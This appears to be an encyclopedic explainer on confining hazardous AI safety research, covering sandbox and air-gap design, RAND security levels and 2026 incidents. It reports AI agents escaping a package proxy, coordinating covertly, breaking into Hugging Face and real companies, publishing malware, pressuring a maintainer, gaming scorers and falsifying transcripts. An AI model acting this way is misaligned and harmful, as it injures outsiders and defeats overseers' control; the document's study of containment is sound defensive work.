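# Confining risky AI safety research: isolated test environments, restricted publication and oversight at scale

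## What is risky AI safety research, and what would it mean to confine it?

Some research meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer is itself hazardous. To test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, researchers have to draw out that ability, often after switching off the protections that apply to ordinary users. The results can also help attackers. In 2026 several models under test acted on computers and people outside their test environments. Companies and governments then had to decide whether to confine such research to sealed environments and limit what researchers publish.

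The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an example of this research on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks and defence. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models began with network access but no login credentials, and AISI had not planted a route in for them to find. AISI told them to take administrative control of the company's research systems and gave them no further guidance.

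Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, where a run is one attempt at one test task. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that reached the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had recorded the first complete solution of an easier range only in April. That range was a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, and an Anthropic model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The December result is limited because no security team was watching the simulated network and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

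AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, including classifiers, which are filters that block attempts to use a model for hacking. With the filters on, a failed run would be hard to interpret, since the model might lack the skill or a filter might have stopped it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which concerns an earlier test, explains that the institute switches the filters off to find the most a model can do, and OpenAI (2026) gives the same reason for lowering safeguards in some outside tests of its models. A determined attacker may get past the filters or obtain a copy of the model without them, so the developer needs to know beforehand what the model could do for that attacker.

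### The kinds of research at issue

Zero Energy is a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. In biology, such tests often compare groups of people. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a study in which non-experts with access to an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the practical work. CSIS considers the useful measure to be how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, which a raw test score does not show.

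Elicitation means getting a model to do as much as it can, by giving it tools, letting it run for longer, training it further or disabling its safeguards. It can greatly change a test's result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. Other researchers then put better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because someone may always find a better way to use the model. Evaluators are therefore under pressure to make their tests more permissive, which makes the tests more dangerous.

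Robustness researchers attack safeguards to find out whether they hold, then strengthen them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how a team at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. Until the developer fixes such a flaw, attackers could use a full account of it to exploit it.

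Researchers also train models to show a bad trait on purpose, to study it and test ways of detecting it. One such trait is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. In late 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In such games, one team typically prepares a set of models, some with a hidden trait, and a second team tries to work out which ones have it. Training a model to deceive its testers creates a new hazard. AISI acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that evaluators' work may produce systems that pose higher risks than the ones they started with, and that those systems need protection to match.

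### Three hazards

Research of these kinds can do harm in three ways, and they call for different precautions.

The model may act on the outside world during the test. Evaluators often give it a persistent goal and an attacker's tools, and it may pursue the goal through someone else's systems. This happened in the AISI test of July 2026, where agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

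The model, its weights or the attack tools that researchers built around it may also leak. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Many tests use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the guardrails of the public one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points to the risk of an insider who gives weights to a foreign government or uses an unguarded model for a cyberattack, and of an outsider who gets in through a company's weak security.

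Finally, a published finding may help someone do harm even if the test went well and nothing leaked. The later literature calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. An obvious case is a paper on a safeguard's weak point. A less obvious one is a paper describing a biological AI tool, because AI coding agents may be able to rebuild the tool from it. A study that AISI released in October 2026 examined whether agents can rebuild published tools of this kind from limited information. Where they can, withholding the tool itself protects very little.

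| Hazard | Isolating the test | Restricting publication |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts on the outside world | Addresses it directly | No effect |
| The model, its weights or the attack tools leak | Closes the network route during the test; leaves theft by insiders and theft of copies kept elsewhere | No effect on theft |
| The published finding helps someone do harm | No effect | Addresses it, until others make the same finding |

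Neither measure deals with leaks by people, which require control over who may access the model. In 2024, for example, AISI kept named lists of staff for each group, gave access only to those who needed it, and used code names for each company and testing exercise. Leaks also damage the research itself. Evaluators can claim to have found what attackers would find only while they have an advantage, such as access to a model without safeguards, which attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators and attackers are on essentially the same footing once the weights are stolen or openly released.

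### From "boxing" to working agents

Writers on AI risk discussed confinement, usually called "boxing", long before capable AI systems existed. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, examined one version of the idea, an "oracle" AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. One difficulty is that a sufficiently capable oracle might persuade the person reading its answers to let it out.

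*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, treats containment as a software engineering problem. It proposes principles for a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which a program's actions cannot affect other systems. The sandbox is meant to guard against information leaks, cyberattacks from the inside and manipulation of the people in charge, and researchers could use it for programs at every level of ability.

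Both works anticipated a good deal, but evaluators now confine systems that are less like oracles and more like agents, which run commands, write and install software, and work towards a goal for hours. An oracle needs only one channel to pass text to a reader, while an agent needs a computer with tools, and the people running it need their own channels. After the July failures, OpenAI cut back its models' internet connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had other AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found ways to gain limited internet access through almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

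Early writers worried that an AI would manipulate the person guarding it. In the AISI test, an agent used false identities to try to pressure a stranger, the maintainer of a public software project, into approving malicious code, but he refused.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) holds that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Confinement therefore applies to a model's training and the company's internal use of it, as well as to the formal tests before release.

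### The proposal in its strong and graded forms

Under the strong form of the proposal, researchers would do all such work on air-gapped systems, which have no network connection to the outside world, and would not publish the results.

OpenAI moved towards isolation in October 2026, when it resumed training its most capable models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the substitute, an "offline world" of stored web pages, and reports the company's view that training and most evaluation can do without the live internet. This falls short of an air gap, which OpenAI considers unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing processes need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The company reported the weaknesses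 it found to the suppliers of the affected software and wrote about them publicly instead of keeping them secret.

In the graded form, the limits rise with the risk. Harmless tests run under light restrictions, while an unguarded model with strong hacking skills gets a closed network, constant monitoring and a short list of people who may read the results. AISI's response to its own failure followed this pattern. It paused only its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most activity about two months later, with tighter control of internet access and monitoring of tests while they run. In August OpenAI likewise required stricter isolation, network limits and protection of weights for its higher-capability models, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

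Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises a more detailed sequence of tests proposed by Ava Callegari of WebProNews. Tests would begin on simulated networks with artificial targets, then move to instrumented environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would contact outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval. CSIS suggests a comparable middle course for publication, in which developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for an auditor to judge the work but omit anything that would serve as instructions for misuse.

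The first reason for confinement is to protect people outside the experiment, who never agreed to take part. Their protection should not depend on a model's restraint, but in July it partly did, because AISI had left the internet open and had not told the agents how they might use it. The institute had accepted that risk with weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as they improved. The delay would have mattered less if the network had been closed by default. Isolated tests can still be informative. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and the range still showed a large advance in ability, though the misconfigured starting point makes this weaker evidence than it looks. The case for secrecy is that a published attack method cannot be withdrawn, and defenders may need months to fix what an attacker can exploit the same day.

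Opponents of strict confinement argue that it is expensive and may hide risks. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a report by Lowyat.NET, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that air-gapping would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the added security would justify the cost. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model would do in their hands and lead a developer to release it with too little protection. Secrecy also has drawbacks for safety. Outsiders cannot check unpublished results, and AISI published its account of the July failure so that other evaluators could learn from it. Secrecy may not keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for long either. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the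 hacking ability of closed models released only four to seven months earlier.

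## How is a test environment cut off from the world?

A language model produces text, which affects a computer only when another program finds a command in it and runs that command. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The program sends the model its instructions and a record of the work so far, runs any command in the model's reply, and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps. The paper compares the model to an untrusted user, and the surrounding program to the operating system that controls what the user may do.

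Evaluators isolate a test by choosing where those commands run and what they can reach from there.

### The path of a command

Inspect is AISI's open-source software for testing models. Both Inspect and the model run outside the sandbox, the model often on its developer's machines. When the model requests a list of the files in a folder, for example, Inspect receives the request and sends the matching command into the sandbox. The command runs there, and Inspect passes the output back to the model, which produces its next request.

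AISI released sandboxing tools for Inspect in August 2025. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for keeping the model separate from its actions, since nothing happens inside the sandbox unless Inspect starts it from outside. The separation also lets evaluators change the sandbox without rebuilding the test, so they can use a stronger sandbox for a more capable model.

Isolation also keeps valuable things out of the agent's reach. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, runs Inspect on its own platform, Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, only the program outside the sandbox can call the model. The sandbox doesn't contain the address of the model's servers or a password for them. An agent that gained full control of its sandbox would still not have the model's weights or a way to start more copies of itself through the evaluator's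 account.

The separation has gaps that evaluators have to manage. *Sandboxing*, AISI's technical guide to this part of Inspect, explains that a tool's own code runs outside the sandbox and only the work it explicitly sends in runs inside. Inspect's web search tool, for example, works even when the sandbox has no network. Some developers also offer web search and code execution on their own servers, beyond the evaluator's control. In *Isolation Levels*, METR advises evaluators to treat these services as network access and leave them off in high-risk tests. AISI also foresees agents trying to attack Inspect itself from inside the sandbox.

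### Tools, host and network

Alongside its toolkit, AISI published a protocol that classifies isolation along three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model may use and whether it may run code at all. A model that can only write answers cannot directly damage a computer. The host axis covers the boundary between the sandbox and the machine it runs on. A strong boundary stops code in the sandbox from taking over that machine. The network axis covers contact with other systems, including the internet.

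Strong isolation on one axis does not make up for weak isolation on another. In AISI's failed test of July 2026, the agents had internet access, so they could reach outsiders without breaking out of the test environment. Conversely, an agent without network access may gain it by taking over the host, which usually has its own connections.

### What the sandbox shares with its host

Sandboxes differ most in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, to open files, use memory and send data. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it.

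An ordinary container is a walled-off group of programs that uses the host's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let code in the container take over the host. Some containers filter system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The best-known filter, gVisor, imitates a kernel and handles these calls itself, so they do not reach the real kernel directly. A virtual machine has its own kernel but shares the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several virtual ones. A microVM is a slimmed-down virtual machine that starts quickly. The strongest option is to give the test a physical machine to itself.

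Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran the same data-analysis job in five sandbox products on one Linux server, each with its default settings, and counted how many kinds of system call reached the host. The ordinary container made 62 kinds and gVisor 41, while the three microVM products made 8, 13 and 25. When fewer kinds of call reach the host, an attacker has less of its code to search for flaws.

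Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel functions that known attacks have relied on. It could reach 5 of them in gVisor, 7 in one microVM product, and 11 and 12 in the other two microVM products, about as many as the 11 in the ordinary container. Reaching a function does not mean that an attack on it would succeed, but the result is a reason to check a product's settings rather than rely on its type.

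Maintenance varied even more. The makers of the underlying engines generally released fixes on the day a flaw became public, but some products built on those engines were more than 471 days behind. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not rank the products overall, because operators face different threats. They also left out attacks that use unpublished flaws, so their results are little evidence of how well these products would contain a model that can find new ones.

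*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could reliably break out of containers with common configuration mistakes in a test called SandboxEscapeBench. It also found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too capable for the public version of the test to measure.

Stronger boundaries make a test environment slower and less convenient to use. In Hawk's virtual machines, memory and processing power have preset limits, some older programs do not run, and the first start on a new machine can take a few minutes. In one tightly controlled configuration, the system records each program before letting it start. METR found that a script launching programs one after another made about 35 launches a second in this configuration, compared with about 410 in a looser one. The difference disappeared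 with 64 such scripts running at once, so the slowdown depends heavily on what the agent is doing.

None of Hawk's hardened sandboxes can use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models. If part of a task needs a GPU, the evaluator has to run that part in an ordinary container, which provides weaker isolation. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR recommends either blocking internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval of actions, or using dedicated machines. Tests of whether a model can do AI research are likely to need GPUs, so they may have to run with the weaker isolation.

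| Type of sandbox | What it shares with the host | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | Cheap and fast; can use GPUs |
| Container with a filtered system interface | The host's kernel, but only through the filter | Extra work on system calls; no GPUs on Hawk |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | Memory set aside in advance; some programs fail; no GPUs on Hawk |
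| Separate hardware | Nothing, unless someone connects it to a network or shared storage | Full speed, but the evaluator pays for a whole machine |

AISI's toolkit covers much of this range. It supports Docker, a common container system, for simple tests and Kubernetes, which manages many containers at once, for larger ones. It also supports virtual machines, through software called Proxmox, for high-risk evaluations.

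### Degrees of network access

An agent with open internet access can contact any public system. It can look up documentation and install software as a human programmer would, but it can also attack strangers' computers.

A test environment can limit internet access to a list of allowed sites. On Hawk's strict setting, a proxy (a program that passes traffic between two networks) checks each request against the list. By default it accepts only requests that read data, so an agent can download a public code project from GitHub but cannot upload changes to it. Even a request to read a page sends some information out to the site, and METR warns that the proxy does not control what an agent writes into such a request or what the site does in response.

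A package proxy serves the narrower purpose of supplying software libraries to a sandbox that has no internet connection of its own. Software projects depend on these libraries, which programmers download from public collections. The proxy fetches them for the sandbox and keeps copies. OpenAI's models exploited the package proxy in their test environment in July 2026, as Beardslee recounts in *In AI, No One Can Hear the Sandbox Scream*.

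An environment with such a proxy is not air-gapped, because an air-gapped environment has no connection to outside networks. The proxy is connected to both the sandbox and the internet, and only its software keeps the two apart. If that software has a flaw or someone sets its rules wrongly, an agent may be able to use the internet connection.

A simulated internet is a private network of machines that imitate outside services. OpenAI's "offline world" and AISI's Zero Energy range are examples. The agent can search or attack inside the simulation without affecting anyone outside it, but the simulation is somewhat less realistic than the real internet. The protection still depends on the outer boundary. If one machine in the simulation also has a route to the real internet, the agent may find that route.

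Default settings matter because evaluators build many test environments and can overlook one line of configuration. If an evaluator supplies no network settings, Inspect creates a Docker container with no network. A custom configuration replaces all the defaults, including this one, and Docker then allows outbound internet access unless the new file forbids it. Hawk, by contrast, keeps the network closed unless someone requests access. On its strict setting, it won't start a task that requests internet access if the evaluator has allowed none.

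### What an agent can learn from inside

Isolation also has to limit what the agent can find out about the people testing it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment on this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can extend with new tools. Researchers placed OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to discover as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside network access except through internal proxies that connected the agent to language models.

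The agent identified AISI by name and worked out the full name of an employee operating it. It also identified the institute's cloud provider and the hardware in use, and learned how AISI routes its requests to models. From the names of more than a thousand specially trained models, it reconstructed an accurate timeline of AISI's research themes. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

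AISI is concerned for two main reasons. Many tests let an agent contact services that the evaluator does not control, and the agent could include sensitive details in what it sends them. An outsider could also plant text on a web page to get the agent to do this. AISI uses code names to hide which company's model it is testing, so a list of its research projects is a serious leak.

The other concern is evaluation awareness. OpenClaw concluded from its surroundings and its prior knowledge of AISI's work that it was in a sandboxed test. A model that concludes this may behave differently or deliberately underperform. Removing every identifying detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment is itself a sign of a test. The researchers had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can learn but not how often one would investigate without being asked.

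### What an air gap demands

Evaluators often test a model by sending requests to its developer's servers over the internet. They can still remove every network connection from the sandbox, but Inspect needs one to reach the model, so the test as a whole is not air-gapped.

The evaluator can close the gap completely only by running the model inside the test environment. This requires a copy of the model's weights and enough computing hardware to run it, often for many long attempts at once. A developer already has both, but an outside institute would have to obtain the weights and buy or borrow the machines. The extra copy would also give thieves another target. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, reported that the largest models' weights take up terabytes, which should make theft easier to notice.

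Staff also have to bring software into an air-gapped environment. Inspect has a setting for air-gapped machines that uses only software already stored there and stops the test at the start if anything is missing. Some components have to be downloaded beforehand on a connected machine. Staff also have to keep bringing in security updates, because AISI makes operators responsible for updating the container software and the host. Without a reliable way to transfer these updates, an air-gapped system may keep known flaws long after connected systems have fixed them.

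The people running the test also need access from inside, which was the basis of Steven Adler's objection to air-gapping. The *Security Architecture Overview* of a proposed security standard for AI companies describes a partial solution, an air-gapped network that spans several sites joined by encrypted links. The sites include remote offices in cities such as San Francisco, so staff could work away from the data centre. Every office would have to meet the same security requirements, including American intelligence guidance on buildings for classified work, so much of the cost would remain.

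Even an air gap can fail. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the ways to attack AI systems, along with reading the signals that equipment gives off. Staff who carry files in and out also link the environment to the outside, though much more slowly than a cable would.

### RAND's security levels

How much protection a copy of the weights needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop:

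- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional criminals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort.
- Level 3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- Level 4: the ordinary operations of leading state cyber agencies and similar institutions.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

RAND identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The levels concern people trying to steal a model and do not directly measure how well a company could contain a model acting from inside. Some protections serve both purposes, since a network without outside connections blocks traffic in either direction.

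RAND noted that commercial models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A copy used only for dangerous tests serves no customers, so developers could isolate it more strictly than the product if they can spare the hardware.

Work on Level 5, the highest level, has since become more concrete. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, later wrote a report for IFP, an American think tank, setting out the actions needed to make Level 5 possible across hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. The Institute for Security and Technology hosts a task force on Level 5 with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and national security officials.

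*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for Level 5, the level that includes the air-gapped network. Its 43 controls are meant to protect against nation-states by 2028 or 2029, which is too late for the tests that evaluators are running now. It begins with buildings, hardware and staffing because companies have to plan these years ahead. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, examines gaps in the security of AI data centres more generally.

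In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's levels from weights to the ideas behind AI systems. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but ideas also exist in documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation. For the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They doubt that companies could do all of this without government help. Dangerous research findings are similarly hard to contain, because people can remember them after leaving the building.

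### Choosing settings for three tests

AISI advises evaluators to match containment to the risk of the work. Anthropic similarly builds a different containment system for each of its three main agent products because the products' audiences differ. The settings below apply this approach to a biology question set, a coding agent and an unrestricted hacking agent.

Testing a model on written biology questions requires little technical isolation. The evaluator turns off every tool, including any web search on the developer's servers, so the model can only write answers. It runs no commands, so a virtual machine is unnecessary. The danger is that the answers may help someone make a weapon, so the evaluator should restrict who can read the questions and transcripts, and store them securely. If the test uses a version of the model without safeguards, whoever hosts it must also protect the weights.

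A coding agent that repairs ordinary software has to run code, some of which may be faulty or come from strangers. A microVM suits this work because it keeps mistakes away from the host's kernel. The agent should receive a copy of one project and no passwords. In its guidance on using Docker's microVM sandboxes with coding agents, the University of Cambridge warns that each extra folder shared with the agent lets it read or change more.

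The evaluator should install the necessary libraries in advance and leave the network off. If the task requires new libraries partway through, read-only access to a short list of package sites is safer than access to the open internet. Full air-gapping would be hard to justify here because the main risk is accidental damage, which the microVM and closed network already limit.

An unrestricted hacking agent needs the strongest settings, because the test gives it the skills and instructions to break into computers. It should work inside virtual machines on dedicated hardware, against a simulated network with no route to the internet. Each run should have its own sandbox, so that agents in different runs cannot contact one another. The evaluator should turn off every tool that runs on the developer's servers. METR recommends that in high-risk runs a person review the agent's actions as they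 happen and be able to stop the run, since isolation does not control what an agent does inside the test environment.

Whether to air-gap this last test depends partly on who runs it. A developer can run the model beside the simulated network and disconnect both. An outside evaluator that uses the developer's servers has to leave one connection open, between Inspect and the model. To close it, the evaluator would need its own copy of an unguarded model with strong hacking skills. If the evaluator lacks Level 4 or 5 security, holding that copy might replace a small risk of escape with a larger risk of theft.

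## What went wrong in the tests of 2026?

In July and August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against outside organisations or people. All three had been running hacking evaluations with the models' usual cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's agents broke through the restrictions on their network. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that the company believed they didn't have, while AISI had left its connection open on purpose.

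### OpenAI: agents break out and attack Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents involved had no direct internet access. To install software they used a package proxy inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces how agents turned the proxy into a message board and then into a way out. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform stores AI models and datasets for other developers. These are the main events, with some details from OpenAI's longer technical report:

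- 8 May: An agent in training tried to reach the internet through the proxy and failed.
- 12–13 May: Agents began leaving notes for one another on the proxy.
- 26 May: Agents reached the internet through the proxy. At about this time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
- 26–27 June: Agents gained administrator control of the proxy. A security alert led staff to the evaluation responsible, and they let it continue.
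- 4–7 July: The agents' traffic brought the proxy down. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its hacking evaluations.
- 8 July: Agents got online again through a different flaw and started a new message board.
- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 19–20 July: An alert about OpenAI's own systems led the company to its agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face.
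- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

The problems began during ordinary training tasks. OpenAI had accidentally set the agent of 8 May an impossible task, because completing its spreadsheet required linked files that the agent could not open. The agent of 12 May lacked a scientific database and left a note asking others to upload it. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing or getting round their restrictions, and that agents did this more often as one training run went on. That run contributed to the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack.

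OpenAI staff saw warning signs twice before the proxy failed. A team noticed the message board in late May, but no wider response followed. On 27 June, responders traced unusual network activity to a hacking evaluation and found its agents using the proxy as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. They repaired the damaged server, and the tests restarted two days later.

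Those tests used ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked on a task for longer were also more likely to join the board.

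OpenAI let two outside researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided the work among themselves, and one gave hundreds of assignments to others.

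Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents obtained flags, so the attack gained them nothing.

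Some agents joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on the company's systems, and within six minutes a fellow agent posted an instruction to go ahead. Agents had begun adopting goals from each other's messages that no human had set.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. In less than 13 hours they went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They took credentials, a limited amount of private data and four private code repositories, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used accounts belonging to other companies' customers. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers'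 data or its products.

METR's counts are approximate. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at 7–13 July, which left out the training runs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR judged that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

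The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors read.

### Anthropic: a connection that should not have existed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

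All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, which tests models for several developers. Each model received a fictional scenario and a flag to find. Its instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet was in fact available, and the models could reach it without defeating any barrier.

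The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

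Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

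The third model, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped later in the run, after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic at first described these events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of that interpretation because the company had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

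To find out why the models had carried on, researchers replayed the transcripts from chosen points, sometimes after editing the evidence. The research model continued its attack in most replays, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

The results for Mythos 5 were the most worrying. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only 1% of its actions. In the replays, stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge that the internet might be real but did not significantly change what it did. When told unmistakably that it was dealing with a live internet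 host, it stopped short of publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Anthropic also tested a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Evaluators can easily add such an instruction, and Anthropic thinks clearer limits would probably have helped in the original tests. The replays suggest that one instruction at the start of a run lasting 10 hours or more would protect only weakly. Anthropic cautions that edited transcripts may not reproduce how a model would behave in a complete run, and that it used AI systems to classify most of the results.

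The first search had also missed an incident. In August Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found nothing else as serious.

### Irregular's other customers

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the real company became a target because Irregular's engineers had checked the fictional name but overlooked a little-known website that used it. The models attacked the simulated target as intended in most runs, but in a handful they attacked the real website, which had such weak security that most leading models could break into it.

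The same scenario affected several of Irregular's customers, which the company does not name. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That helps explain why nobody noticed, especially since the log of a hacking test is full of suspicious activity even when the test goes as planned.

Meta and Google also disclosed cases, and The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists both companies alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Google's Gemini model attacked some websites, according to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), an essay by Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, counts Meta's Muse Spark case among those that exposed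 weak test environments.

Irregular says its customers' disclosures after 30 July all concern the issue Anthropic had already made public. Those cases are therefore poor evidence that many evaluators made the same mistake independently. They do show that a fault at one supplier can affect tests at several developers at once.

### AISI: an open connection

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a real attacker would. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's own systems, and none tried to break out. AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

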